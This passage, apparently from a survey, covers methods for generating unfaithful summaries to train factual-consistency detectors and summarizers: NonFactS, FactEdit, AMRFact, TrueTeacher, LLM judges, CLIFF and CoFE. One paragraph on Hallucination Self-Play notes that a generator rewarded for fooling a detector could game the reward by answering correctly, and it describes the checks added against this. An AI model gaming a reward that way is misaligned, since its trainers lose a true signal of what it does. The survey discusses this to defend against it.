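The benchmarks consist mostly of CNN/DM summaries, where intrinsic errors dominate, so the result does not show that intrinsic errors matter twice as much in general. The experiment also sorted the negatives by their code, and about a third of those with the extrinsic code were not extrinsic. Removing the "intrinsic" negatives therefore left many intrinsic errors in the data.

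A newer experiment, on training a summarizer, also supports using a mixture. *TrueBrief* trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to prefer good summaries to corrupted ones. The model's faithfulness score was 0.73 without any corrupted summaries and 0.71 with intrinsic errors alone. Adding mild extrinsic errors, which affect as little as one sentence, raised the score to 0.77, but adding heavy ones, which are spread over at least half the text, left it at 0.71. These are small differences on one model, but they suggest that the amount of invented material matters as well as its presence.

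### NonFactS: half a summary and some random words

Every step of Falsesum's elaborate preparation can introduce mistakes. *NonFactS* (Soleimani, Monz and Worring, 2023) replaces almost all of that preparation with a random choice of words. It cuts a reference sentence in half and has BART complete it, given the article and a shuffled list of words. During training, the list mixes words from the article with half of the words from the missing part of the sentence. For "Shanghai has long been a unique city in China", BART gets the first few words and a list containing "city", "massive", "make", "unique" and "country".

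To make a negative, they fill the list only from the article and mask every article word that also appears in the reference sentence. The list for Shanghai becomes "hub", "massive", "housing", "country" and "make", and BART writes "Shanghai has long been a hub for housing." The list always holds more words than BART needs. In early trials where BART had to use every word, the sentences were worse because some of the words were unrelated to the topic.

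The method offers no choice of error type and controls the place of the error only roughly, by keeping either the first or the last half of the sentence. Even so, it scores 77.2 on the same four benchmarks, against 74.2 for Falsesum, with the same classifier and number of examples. Without MNLI it still scores 75.9. It does worse than Falsesum only on QAGS, with 72.5 against 75.1. Soleimani and colleagues found that QAGS labels many ungrammatical but factually correct sentences as inconsistent. Their own negatives are grammatical, so their detector was not trained to reject ungrammatical sentences.

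Both methods still do poorly on the XSum part of the SummaC benchmark. NonFactS scores 53.2 or 54.0, depending on the size of the classifier, and Falsesum scores 51.1, while a simple check of whether the names in a summary occur in the article scores 63.3. Soleimani and colleagues again blame garbled summaries, such as one in which "barron and his wife barron" move from the White House to the White House. They also tried making negatives from XSum, with no significant improvement. But the success of the name check suggests another cause. It catches names from outside the article, which are extrinsic errors, the most common kind on XSum. NonFactS feeds its generator words from the article, and Falsesum's generator tends to copy from the article even when given the code for extrinsic errors, so a detector trained on either method's negatives sees few extrinsic errors.

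NonFactS can also work without reference summaries, which is useful in a new field where nobody has written any. It removes a random sentence from the article and uses it in place of the reference. With 100,000 examples, RoBERTa scores only 57.8 this way, compared with 75.9 when it has real references. With 400,000 examples and a stronger classifier, ALBERT, the gap on CNN/DM nearly disappears (80.7 against 80.9). On XSum, random sentences do better than references, 79.1 against 72.5. That makes sense if most XSum references contain unsupported material, though the rest of an article may not support the removed sentence either.

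### FactEdit: one phrase at a time

FactEdit, by Balachandran and colleagues, uses an extraction program to pick out a single subject, relation or object to mask, then fills the gap from BART's 5th- to 15th-ranked candidates. This controls the place of the error more precisely than NonFactS does, but FactEdit has no code for the type of error. Masking a subject usually produces a wrong "who", and masking a relation usually produces a wrong "what happened". Whether the replacement comes from the article depends on which candidates fall in those ranks.

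FactEdit is used to train a corrector, so a fifth of its training examples are unaltered references, included to train the corrector to leave good summaries alone. On XSum, correction raised the share of summaries that a detector accepted by about 13 points among those with errors in who did what, but by only about 2 points among those with hallucinated or otherwise uncheckable content. This is the same weakness as before, but these errors are also harder to correct because the article may contain nothing to replace an invented fact.

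### AMRFact: editing the meaning

*AMRFact* chooses the error before a model generates any text. It first converts a reference sentence into an abstract meaning representation (AMR), a graph of what the sentence means, regardless of its phrasing. The nodes are concepts, such as people, things and events, and the edges are relations between them, such as "doer", "recipient" or "time". AMRFact then makes one of five kinds of edit to the graph, taken from the error types of Pagnoni and colleagues, and a pretrained model turns the edited graph back into a sentence. The examples below start from a sentence saying that the tennis player Martina Hingis has ended a two-year ban after a positive drug test at Wimbledon in 2007.

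| Error type | Edit to the graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Add or remove a negation, or swap a concept for its opposite | "ended" becomes "began" |
| Entity | Exchange doer and recipient, or swap a name or number for another from the article | another player replaces Hingis |
| Circumstance | Swap a place or time, or make a possibility stronger | "2007" becomes "2014" |
| Discourse link | Reverse the order of events, or cause and effect | "after testing positive" becomes "before testing positive" |
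| Out of article | Swap in a name, place or time that the article lacks | "Wimbledon" becomes "All England Club" |

Some of these errors are hard to make by editing the words directly. In one case, AMRFact removes the concept "consider" from the graph of a sentence about Donald Trump and special counsel Robert Mueller. The new sentence says that Trump "will fire" Mueller, with the grammar adjusted to fit. The last example in the table is less convincing, since the All England Club is where Wimbledon takes place. It is unsupported by the strict definition, but few readers would call it a mistake.

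The raw output contains many negatives that follow from the reference or stray from the article. To remove them, AMRFact's filter, NegFilter, keeps a negative $S^{-}$ only if

$$N(S^{+}, S^{-}) < 0.9 \quad\text{and}\quad B(D, S^{-}) > -1.8$$

*N* is an entailment classifier's score for the claim that the negative follows from the reference sentence $S^{+}$. *B* is BARTScore, the average log-probability that BART assigns to each token of the negative, given the article *D*. The threshold of −1.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about 17% per token. AMRFact uses the two thresholds that gave the best results on the validation part of its benchmark.

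AMRFact generated 141,570 negatives, but only about 7,900 remain in the final dataset after filtering, alongside an equal number of references. BARTScore also penalizes awkward or surprising wording, so the filter probably discards some correctly labeled negatives because of their phrasing.

Yet the smaller dataset works much better. *AMRFact* tests on summaries by BART-era systems and reports an average balanced accuracy of 68.2 with the filter and 61.1 without it. The filtered score is the average of 72.3 on CNN/DM and 64.1 on XSum. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in 2023, gave almost the same result, 67.9. With the same base model, Falsesum scored lower than the FactCC rules on this test, both before and after filtering.

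Removing any one error type lowered the average score. Leaving out discourse link errors caused the largest drop, 4.8 points, and leaving out entity errors, which FactCC already supplies, caused the smallest, 1.7. GPT-4 Turbo found discourse link errors in only five of 1,000 sampled Falsesum negatives, so *AMRFact* seems to supply an error type that Falsesum mostly lacks. But these errors make up just 3.7% of *AMRFact*'s negatives, fewer than 300 sentences. A drop of almost five points from removing so few examples is surprising, and the margin of error on each dataset is two to three points, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

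*AMRFact* also examined 50 inconsistent summaries that its detector had judged consistent. Fourteen contained material from outside the article, which was true in eight cases. One of the eight correctly called Martyn Williams a former captain of Wales, a fact the article never mentions. The detector may have relied on what its base model had learned in pretraining. Training on negatives that contain true but unsupported facts might correct this, but none of the four methods is designed to produce them.

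AMRFact can be classed as either rule-based or model-generated. A model writes the sentence, which makes the negative model-generated by the usual definition. But a fixed rule determines what will be false, as in FactCC, so errors that are not on the list occur only by accident. The model mainly makes the prose smoother. GPT-4 Turbo rated the coherence of AMRFact's negatives at 3.01 out of 5 and FactCC's at 2.24.

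The wording of the negatives seems to account for less of the gain than filtering does. AMRFact's negatives beat those made with the FactCC rules by 3.7 points without the filter and by 2.4 points when both sets are filtered. Filtering raises the score by more than seven points for either set, so it makes sense to filter existing rule-made negatives before building a better generator.

### What control costs

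More control generally requires more preparation:

| Method | Choice of type | Choice of place | Tools besides the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsesum | intrinsic or extrinsic, the latter unreliable | any predicate or argument | grammar analysis, dictionary forms |
| NonFactS | none | first or last half of the sentence | a list of common words to skip |
| FactEdit | none | one subject, relation or object | extraction of subject, relation and object |
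| AMRFact | five types | any suitable part of the graph | meaning parser, database of opposites, two filter models |

The tools these methods need are a particular obstacle outside English. AMRFact needs a parser to turn a summary into a graph and a second model to turn the graph back into text, and a weakness in either makes the negative summaries worse. NonFactS would be the easiest to adapt to another language, though its experiments are all in English.

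Large language models remove much of this preparation, because a prompt can specify the type and place of an error. *PrefixNLI* (2025) has prompts for different kinds of error, such as changing a minor detail or merging several facts into a false generalization, and the model inserts a tag where the summary goes wrong. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* also specifies difficulty, with levels from obvious to subtle. Models don't always follow such instructions. In *HAD*, a manual check of a sample of GPT-4o's insertions found that only 66.37% fit the requested type and met the other criteria. That figure covers eleven types across many tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with Falsesum's 65% for the extrinsic code, but it doesn't suggest a large improvement.

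Precise control over the errors may also matter less than it seems. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of making negatives in seven languages without a parser. In the first, a language model inserts a specified type of error into each sentence of a good summary. In the second, it rewrites the article so that every sentence contradicts the original, then summarizes the rewritten article faithfully. The second method gives no control over which errors reach the summary, but it produced the two best detectors. Both were trained only on English data, which raised balanced accuracy by an average of 7.8 points across several base models, more than any other language or mixture did. English negatives may therefore be enough to train a detector for another language.

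*Hallucination Self-Play* goes further and drops the fixed error types altogether. It trains a generator of wrong answers to questions about a document by rewarding it for fooling a detector. The detector judges each answer ten times, and if it catches the error in a share *p* of those attempts, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An error that the detector catches once in ten attempts receives a reward of 0.9, while one it never catches receives nothing. This reward alone can't distinguish a correct answer from an error that the detector usually misses, so the model could cheat by answering correctly. To receive any reward, an answer must also either lack the known correct answer or contain a name that is in neither the question nor the document. These checks roughly correspond to intrinsic and extrinsic errors, so the old distinction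 is now used to test the output. Both checks would be hard to apply to summaries in other languages, because a summary has no single correct answer and the program that finds names is built for English.

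## Collecting faulty summaries from weaker systems and labeling them

All the methods so far deliberately introduce errors into a correct text. The alternative is to let summarizers write freely and then check which summaries are wrong. Because the errors aren't inserted, their locations aren't known in advance, and every summary needs a label. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) uses a large language model to label the summaries. Researchers usually call a language model that grades other models' output a judge.

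The errors come from actual summarizing, so they include kinds that nobody thought to write a rule for. In one CNN article, a fire truck sank into a sinkhole in a flooded part of Los Angeles, and fire and city crews worked for hours to get it out. In one summarizer's version, a single firefighter rescued the truck, and the accident caused "extensive flooding". The second mistake reverses cause and effect. AMRFact has to edit a meaning graph to produce an error like that.

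### How TrueTeacher works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train five summarizers on XSum. All are versions of the pretrained model T5, from T5-small, with about 60 million parameters, to T5-11B, with 11 billion.
2. Have each of them summarize the training articles of CNN/DM. The human-written references play no part.
3. Ask FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, whether each summary can be inferred from its article. "Yes" means consistent and "no" means inconsistent.
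4. Train a detector on equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent summaries.

Gekhman and colleagues chose XSum for step 1 because summarizers trained on it rephrase heavily instead of copying. Training on XSum probably also produces more negatives, because many of its reference summaries contain unsupported facts.

The prompt to FLAN-PaLM is a plain question. More elaborate prompts made almost no difference on 1,431 hand-labeled summaries from the FactCC project. Accuracy was 93.6% with the plain question, 93.2% with two worked examples added, and 93.8% with a request for step-by-step reasoning.

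### How strong the summarizers should be

The five summarizers produced nearly 1.4 million labeled summaries, and the share that FLAN-PaLM rejected depends heavily on the size of the model:

| Summarizer | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 88,129 | 190,012 | 68% |
| T5-base | 161,177 | 118,480 | 42% |
| T5-large | 195,681 | 81,986 | 30% |
| T5-3B | 229,097 | 45,662 | 17% |
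| T5-11B | 233,815 | 39,423 | 14% |
| All | 907,899 | 475,563 | 34% |

At these rates, collecting 1,000 negatives requires about 1,500 summaries from T5-small but about 6,900 from T5-11B. The pattern also appears in human labels, so it is not an artifact of the judge. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports question-answering error rates of 51.2% for Llama-2-7B and 4.4% for GPT-4 on *RAGTruth*, a collection of human-labeled model answers based on retrieved documents.

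Weak summarizers may make errors that are too crude to be useful. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* offers some evidence of this, using GPT-4o to mark the unsupported words in summaries by newer models. On CNN/DM, GPT-4o found errors in 64% of the summaries by Llama-3.2-1B and 17% of those by Llama-3.1-8B. In these faulty summaries, 14% of the smaller model's tokens were unsupported, compared with 8% of the larger model's. On SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations, the shares of unsupported tokens were 43% and 23%, and a summary that is nearly half invented is easy to reject. The same project also includes a subtler error, in which the summary says Robert provides the address of a balloon shop when he actually asks Pam to text it to him.

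TrueTeacher's mixture of model sizes is a reasonable compromise, but it leans toward weaker models. T5-small and T5-base together wrote 65% of the inconsistent summaries and only 27% of the consistent ones. A detector that recognized and rejected every summary by these two models would reach a balanced accuracy of about 69% on this data without reading the articles. Gekhman and colleagues do not report checking whether their detector learned a shortcut like this. Taking equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent summaries from each summarizer would remove the shortcut and still leave about 747,000 of the 951,000 examples in the balanced training set.

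The experiments did not include a separate detector for each summarizer's output, so they do not show which size of summarizer supplies the most useful errors. *Fast and Faithful* (2026), which trains detectors for systems that answer from retrieved documents, recommends training data whose error rate and style resemble the output the detector will have to check. Its detectors predicted errors too often when almost everything in the training set was wrong. Balancing the labels addresses the error rate, but T5-small's summaries still differ greatly in style from a current model's.

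*Mycelium* (2026), a survey of work on detecting such errors, calls this kind of data "semi-natural". The errors are genuine, but researchers choose conditions that make them more likely. In TrueTeacher, those conditions are small models and training on XSum.

### What the detector gained

The detector is itself a T5-11B. Gekhman and colleagues compared a baseline trained only on ANLI, a human-written entailment dataset, with a version trained on ANLI plus the TrueTeacher data. They tested both on five sets of human-labeled summaries and measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random consistent summary above a random inconsistent one (50% for guessing).

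| Test summaries | ANLI only | ANLI and TrueTeacher | FLAN-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez et al. (XSum) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| QAGS, XSum part | 83.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| FRANK | 82.1 | 93.6 | 91.4 |
| SummEval | 80.5 | 88.5 | 83.7 |
| QAGS, CNN/DM part | 89.4 | 89.4 | 85.2 |
| Average | 82.7 | 87.8 | 84.9 |

The average rises by about five points, and the detector outscores FLAN-PaLM, the judge that labeled its training data, although the judge is about 50 times larger. This is less surprising given that FLAN-PaLM is a general-purpose model, while the detector does only this task and was trained on hundreds of thousands of machine-written summaries, as well as ANLI's human labels.

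Nearly half of the gain comes from FRANK, though, and almost none from the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated. FLAN-PaLM's own lowest score is on that set, so training on its labels may have helped little there. WeCheck, an earlier detector trained on the combined scores of several other detectors, reaches 83.0 on the same summaries.

Far fewer than a million examples give most of the benefit, and the average is already 86.4 with 100,000. In a comparison with older training sets, each with 100,000 examples based on CNN/DM articles, only TrueTeacher's helped on summaries of XSum articles.

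The method is also easy to use in other languages because it needs no reference summaries or grammar tools. Gekhman and colleagues had a multilingual version of T5 summarize how-to articles in English, French, Spanish and German, and FLAN-PaLM label the results. They then tested detectors on news summaries in 45 languages. A detector trained only on entailment data averaged 73.3. Adding 100,000 English summaries raised this to 75.7, and adding the same number spread over the four languages instead raised it to 77.2, which is only slightly higher. Alfano and colleagues, however, got their best results from English alone.

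### How reliable the labels are

To check FLAN-PaLM's labels, Gekhman and colleagues first tried crowd workers, but their ratings were of extremely poor quality, so the team then used ten researchers with experience of the task. They judged 100 summaries, each read by one person. The labels were right for 49 of the 50 summaries labeled "inconsistent" but only 40 of the 50 labeled "consistent", or 89 in total.

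This direction of error is better for collecting negatives, because almost every negative contains a real error. But the positives are less reliable. If the same rates hold for the whole dataset, about 180,000 of the positives are faulty, and the true share of faulty summaries is about 47% instead of 34%. These figures are rough because they come from only fifty summaries per label. FLAN-PaLM presumably missed the less obvious errors. If so, the 14% for T5-11B is probably a larger underestimate than the 68% for T5-small, and the gap between strong and weak summarizers is narrower than it appears.

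Nearly all the mistakes were among the summaries FLAN-PaLM had labeled consistent, so Gekhman and colleagues tried to filter those. They asked the model whether it was sure of each label and dropped the summary if the answer was no. This removed 15% of the data and, by their estimate, raised label accuracy by about 5%. It didn't help the detector, which scored 86.0 when trained with the filter and 86.4 without it.

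One reason may be that a large detector tolerates a fair amount of label noise. In another experiment, randomly flipping labels until their estimated accuracy fell from 89% to 83.5% lowered the large detector's score only from 86.4 to 85.5. The score of a detector built on the much smaller T5-base fell more, from 81.9 to 79.1.

Yet better labels made a large difference to Falsesum's data, where replacing the original labels with FLAN-PaLM's raised the T5-11B detector's score from 80.8 to 85.3. Random flips may understate the harm done by wrong labels. Falsesum's wrong labels follow a pattern, since they fall on summaries that happened to stay true after a refill, and a detector can learn a regular mistake more readily than a random one. Whatever the reason, anyone who already has a set of synthetic negatives can apparently get much of TrueTeacher's benefit by relabeling it with a judge model.

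Filtering has worked better elsewhere. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model that reasons before it answers, label and explain claims from existing training sets. They threw out every claim whose new label differed from the dataset's, along with unhelpful explanations and examples that added little variety. This cut 52,000 examples to 28,000. The resulting 8-billion-parameter detector averaged 86.4 on a version of F1 that weights both classes equally, compared with 81.2 without any filtering and 83.5 when only the label comparison was left out. Filtering probably worked better here partly because Si and colleagues had a second source of labels to compare with, while FLAN-PaLM was checking its own work.

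### Newer summarizers and newer judges

The procedure doesn't depend on T5 or FLAN-PaLM, which are long out of date. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) repeated it for summaries using newer models. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to question answering in 14 languages.

| Project | Writers | Judge | Evidence for the labels |
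|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | five T5 models | FLAN-PaLM 540B | researchers judged 100 summaries |
| Oh and colleagues | ten models, from BART to GPT-4-turbo | Llama-3-70B | the judge's accuracy on other, human-labeled summaries |
| *Span-Level Fine-Tuning* | four open models, 1 to 8 billion parameters | GPT-4o | earlier research on language models as judges |
| Rykov and colleagues | 24 language models | GPT-4o | three annotators marked 100 answers |

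Oh and colleagues collected 102,640 summaries of news, interviews, chats, meetings, how-to articles, government reports and medical papers. Their judge labeled each sentence, gave a reason and named the type of error. It marked as wrong 51% of the sentences by Phi-2, a small open model, and 6.7% of those by GPT-4-turbo. Newer models did not always have lower error rates. Pegasus, a summarizer from the BART era, had errors in 17% of its sentences, compared with 21% for the newer Mixtral, possibly because Pegasus copies more from the source text.

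They used this data to train Llama-3-8B as a detector, which raised its balanced accuracy on human-labeled sentences from 57.4 to 73.4. The same model trained on 5,853 human-labeled summaries reached 69.8. Unlike TrueTeacher's detector, the one trained on machine-labeled data scored lower than its judge, which reached 77.3. Oh and colleagues estimate that five machine-labeled summaries are about as useful for training as one labeled by people, because a quarter of their data gave 71.6, which is better than the human labels gave. But half of the data gave only 69.4, so scores vary by a couple of points for no clear reason and the five-to-one estimate is shaky.

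Letting models write freely also gives no control over the mix of errors. The ten summarizers mostly added outside information or got names and other participants wrong, and they rarely produced a pronoun with the wrong referent. The detector caught none of these pronoun errors in its test. Oh and colleagues suggest making the rare types synthetically, which would bring back the methods that TrueTeacher was meant to replace.

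Rykov and colleagues found another way to get errors from capable models. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and the 24 models answered the questions without seeing the passages. Most of their answers contained at least one error. GPT-4o then marked the errors, using the passage and the correct answer. Its marks overlapped with the combined marks of three annotators by 71%, measured as the characters both had marked divided by the characters either had marked. The annotators' overlap with one another was only slightly higher, at 77%.

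Rykov and colleagues spent about $535 labeling some 70,000 answers, or less than a cent each. They put the cost of human labels for RAGTruth's question-answering part at roughly $3,000, or about 50 cents an answer. A detector trained on their English data scored an overlap of 58.5% on the Mu-SHROOM benchmark, against 40.3% for one trained on RAGTruth. However, they had deliberately used the same models that wrote Mu-SHROOM's answers, and on two other benchmarks the two detectors were within three points of each other. Their English training set is also several times larger than RAGTruth's, so it's hard to credit the cheaper labels with the gain.

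Some projects use a much smaller model as the judge. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), Mistral-7B labels each answer once, according to whether the text supplied with the question fully supports it. These labels are the main training signal for a detector that takes a language model's internal states as input.

### The judge's blind spots

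A detector trained on a judge's labels also learns the judge's mistakes, and judges can disagree widely. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) had two recent models grade the same 1,000 machine-written summaries in Bengali. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found unsupported content in 25.5% of them, which would give 255 negatives, while GPT-5.2 found none. A human check of 200 summaries showed that GPT-5.2 was too generous, giving high marks despite minor factual errors.

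Label errors can do only modest damage to training. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for answers that three language models had given from documents, some of them very long. A judge's labels for the same answers were only 74.9% accurate, but a detector trained on them had an F1 of 0.643, compared with 0.663 for one trained on the human labels.

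Testing on a judge's labels is much riskier. Chen and colleagues also tried a detector that used the judge's prompt with three examples added. It scored 0.929 against the judge's labels but 0.692 against human labels, because it made many of the same mistakes as the judge. This approach therefore needs a small set of human-labeled summaries, just as synthetic negatives do.

The age of the summarizers also matters, because a detector trained on T5's errors has had no examples of a current model's errors. *FaithBench* (2024), which has human labels for summaries by ten language models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found that detectors were only about 50% accurate. The low accuracy is partly by design. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that FaithBench uses 75 articles whose summaries existing detectors often disagreed on. The result is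 not evidence that older training data caused the failures. Errors can be collected from newer summarizers, but this takes more labeling as the summarizers improve. At GPT-4-turbo's error rate, the judge has to label about 15 sentences to find one negative.

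## Training a summarizer against its own faulty samples

The judges in the last section supplied labels for training detectors. A summarizer can also train against its own faulty summaries. *CLIFF*, by Shuyang Cao and Lu Wang, finds summaries that are probably faulty by using the probabilities the summarizer gave to its words as it wrote them, so it doesn't need a judge.

### Low confidence as a sign of invention

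Cao and Wang first had two annotators mark the errors in 600 summaries that BART and PEGASUS had generated for 150 XSum and 150 CNN/DM articles. On XSum, 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's contained at least one extrinsic error. The annotators used a separate category, "world knowledge", for material that is not in the article but that Wikipedia confirms.

Invented names and numbers tended to begin with a token that the summarizer had given a low probability. One BART summary mentions "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City". The opponent is wrong, and BART gave the first token of "Manchester City" a probability of only 0.10. It gave 0.92 to "Wayne", which is also absent from the article but is correct. These probabilities can therefore help separate inventions from true additions, which a comparison with the article cannot do. Only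 the first token is informative, because once a summarizer has started a name, it usually gives the remaining tokens a high probability, whether or not the name is right.

The resulting procedure is simple:

1. Fine-tune BART on the dataset in the ordinary way.
2. Have it summarize the training articles, and keep all the candidates left at the end of its search, six per article on XSum and four on CNN/DM.
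3. Look up the probability of the first token of every proper noun and number.
4. Keep a summary as a negative if such a probability is below 0.21.

Cao and Wang chose a threshold of 0.21 because it agreed best with their annotations, with an F1 of 74.0 on XSum and 40.5 on CNN/DM. But on XSum, even keeping every BART summary would score about 74 if they computed F1 per summary and counted only extrinsic errors, since 58.7% of the summaries contain such an error. The rule also misses errors that BART made confidently and errors that involve neither a name nor a number.

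### Five other kinds of negative

*CLIFF* compares these low-confidence samples with five kinds of edited reference. The examples below come from a story about a rare short-eared owl. In the reference summary, the owl is recovering after being found emaciated in Flintshire.

| Strategy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replace a name with another of the same type from the article | found emaciated in Bettisfield |
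| Refilled name | Mask a name and let BART fill the gap without the article | found emaciated in a field in South Yorkshire |
| Refilled relation | Mask two grammatically linked phrases and do the same | found dead in London |
| Regeneration from a name | Keep the text before a name and let a summarizer with the article write the rest | found emaciated in Nottinghamshire, now at a wildlife centre |
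| Regeneration from a relation | Cut before the linked phrases instead | found in the grounds of a former coal mine |
| Low-confidence sample | Keep a whole summary that BART wrote | an injured golden owl found in a former coal mine in Lancashire |

Refilling mostly produces extrinsic errors, while regeneration stays closer to the article because the summarizer takes the article as input. For both methods, Cao and Wang kept only results that introduced a name or relation found in neither the article nor the reference.

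### The contrastive loss

For each article, CLIFF needs at least two correct summaries. One is the reference, and the other is a paraphrase made by translating the reference into German and back (FactCC also used back-translation). Cao and Wang discarded paraphrases that introduced new names. During training, they added five random negatives per article on XSum and four on CNN/DM.

The summarizer turns each of these summaries into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. CLIFF averages the outputs of the summarizer's last layer over all the tokens and passes the average through a small extra network. The contrastive loss for one article is

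$$\ell_{CL} = -\frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{a \in P}\ \sum_{b \in P,\ b \neq a} \log \frac{s(a,b)}{\sum_{c \in P \cup N,\ c \neq a} s(a,c)}, \qquad s(a,b) = e^{\cos(h_a,\, h_b)/\tau}$$

*P* is the set of *m* correct summaries, *N* is the set of negatives, and $h_a$ is the vector for summary *a*. The similarity *s* of two summaries depends on the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity, and Cao and Wang set it to 1.

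The numerator measures how close two correct summaries are. The denominator adds up how close the first one is to every other summary, correct or incorrect. The fraction is therefore large when the correct summaries are close together and the negatives are far away. Suppose there are five negatives and all the vectors are identical. The fraction is then 1/6 and each term of the loss is 1.79. If training moves the negatives to right angles with the correct summaries, which stay together, the fraction rises to 0.35 and the term falls to 1.04.

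CLIFF adds this loss to the ordinary one, with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{CL}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is cross-entropy, the usual loss on the reference. The contrastive term changes how the summarizer represents right and wrong summaries, in the hope that better representations also lead to better summaries. It doesn't directly lower the probability of any wrong word. The extra network matters for this, because the summarizer produced more nonsense and repetition without it.

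### Unlikelihood training

The older alternative is unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the negative's words directly. For a negative summary *y′* of article *x*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{UL} = -\sum_{t} \log\left(1 - p(y'_t \mid y'_{<t}, x)\right)$$

where $y'_t$ is the token at position *t* and $y'_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss is small when the summarizer considers every token of the negative improbable.

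This loss penalizes correct words as well as wrong ones, and often penalizes the correct ones more. In the Manchester example, the first token of "Manchester City" adds only 0.11 to the loss because its probability is already low, while "Wayne" adds 2.53. Most words in a faulty summary are correct, and those are often the words to which the summarizer assigns the highest probability. The ordinary loss on the reference has to offset these penalties.

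Cao and Wang trained summarizers with CLIFF and with unlikelihood training on the same negatives. They scored them with QuestEval, which generates questions from the article and the summary and checks whether each text answers the questions generated from the other. CLIFF scored higher than unlikelihood training in 12 of 14 comparisons using BART and in 11 of 14 using PEGASUS. Unlikelihood training sometimes made the summarizer worse, lowering BART's XSum score from 33.09 to 30.86 with regenerated relations as negatives and to 32.01 with low-confidence samples.

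### Whether the source of the negatives mattered

The table gives QuestEval scores for CLIFF with six sets of negatives, and for the ordinary loss alone. The negatives labeled "Other articles" are the summaries of other articles in the same training batch.

| Negatives | BART, XSum | BART, CNN/DM | PEGASUS, XSum | PEGASUS, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.09 | 50.94 | 32.50 | 50.21 |
| Other articles | 33.18 | 50.99 | 32.64 | 51.03 |
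| FactCC rules | 33.15 | 51.02 | 32.96 | 51.00 |
| Entity swap | 33.30 | 51.05 | 33.09 | 51.16 |
| Refilled relation | 33.35 | 51.03 | 33.06 | 51.17 |
| Regenerated relation | 33.22 | 50.96 | 33.16 | 51.16 |
| Low-confidence samples | 33.35 | 51.05 | 33.21 | 50.85 |

With BART on XSum, training on low-confidence samples raises the score by 0.26, and training on entity swaps raises it by 0.21. The two methods tie on CNN/DM. With PEGASUS, the samples do slightly better than the swaps on XSum and clearly worse on CNN/DM. These scores give almost no reason to prefer the summarizer's own errors to entity swaps, which require no model.

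The largest gain in the table is nearly one point, for PEGASUS on CNN/DM. But most of that gain can be had by using summaries of other articles as negatives, which contain no subtle errors to learn from, so on that dataset the extra loss seems to matter more than the kind of negative. On XSum, realistic errors improve the results beyond what the extra loss achieves alone.

For consistency, Cao and Wang used BART to produce the low-confidence and regenerated negatives for both summarizers, so the "own" samples in the PEGASUS columns came from BART. PEGASUS gained more on XSum from BART's mistakes than BART did, which fits Goyal and Durrett's finding that one summarizer's errors can substitute for another's when training a detector.

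Combining different kinds of negatives helped a little. On CNN/DM, BART scored 51.32 with low-confidence samples and entity swaps together, higher than with any single kind. Adding swaps also helped on XSum.

QuestEval measures faithfulness only roughly. Its scores had a correlation of −0.43 on XSum and −0.33 on CNN/DM with the share of wrong words in the annotated summaries, where −1 would be perfect. The FactCC detector did far worse, at −0.02 and −0.13. Cao and Wang therefore had three people compare each system's summaries of 100 articles per dataset with those of the ordinary BART summarizer. The table shows how often they judged each system more or less factual than that baseline; the rest were ties.

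| System | XSum, better | XSum, worse | CNN/DM, better | CNN/DM, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIFF, low-confidence samples | 31.3% | 7.0% | 20.0% | 2.3% |
| CLIFF, other articles | 21.7% | 10.3% | 20.7% | 2.3% |
| Unlikelihood, refilled names | 26.3% | 11.7% | 17.3% | 3.0% |

These gains look much more substantial than a quarter of a QuestEval point. They also confirm that low-confidence samples are better than unrelated summaries on XSum but not on CNN/DM. The improvement on XSum came with a small loss of informativeness, since the raters found the summaries less informative than the baseline's in 13.0% of cases and more informative in 8.7%.

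The human raters saw no summaries from a model trained on entity swaps. Their evaluation shows that training against low-confidence samples works, but not whether it works better than training against rule-based corruptions.

### CoFE: summarizing an invented document

A summarizer can make an error relative to one document while faithfully summarizing another. Wang, Ladhak and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Faithfulness by Augmenting Negative Summaries from Fake Documents*, use this to produce negatives without a confidence rule or a program that finds names. Their method is called CoFE:

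1. Train one model to summarize documents, and a second, the elaborator, to do the reverse and write a document from its reference summary.
2. Have the elaborator expand each reference into an invented document. A summary leaves out most of the details, so the elaborator has to make them up.
3. Have the summarizer summarize the invented document.
4. Use the result as a negative for the original document.

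In one example, Zimbabwe's president and opposition leader "will sign a deal", and the reference summary mentions international doubts about it. In the invented document, they reach a deal on Thursday, and in the negative summary, they reach a deal to end the crisis. This is hardly an error, and it illustrates the method's main risk, which is that an invented detail can reach the summary without being false.

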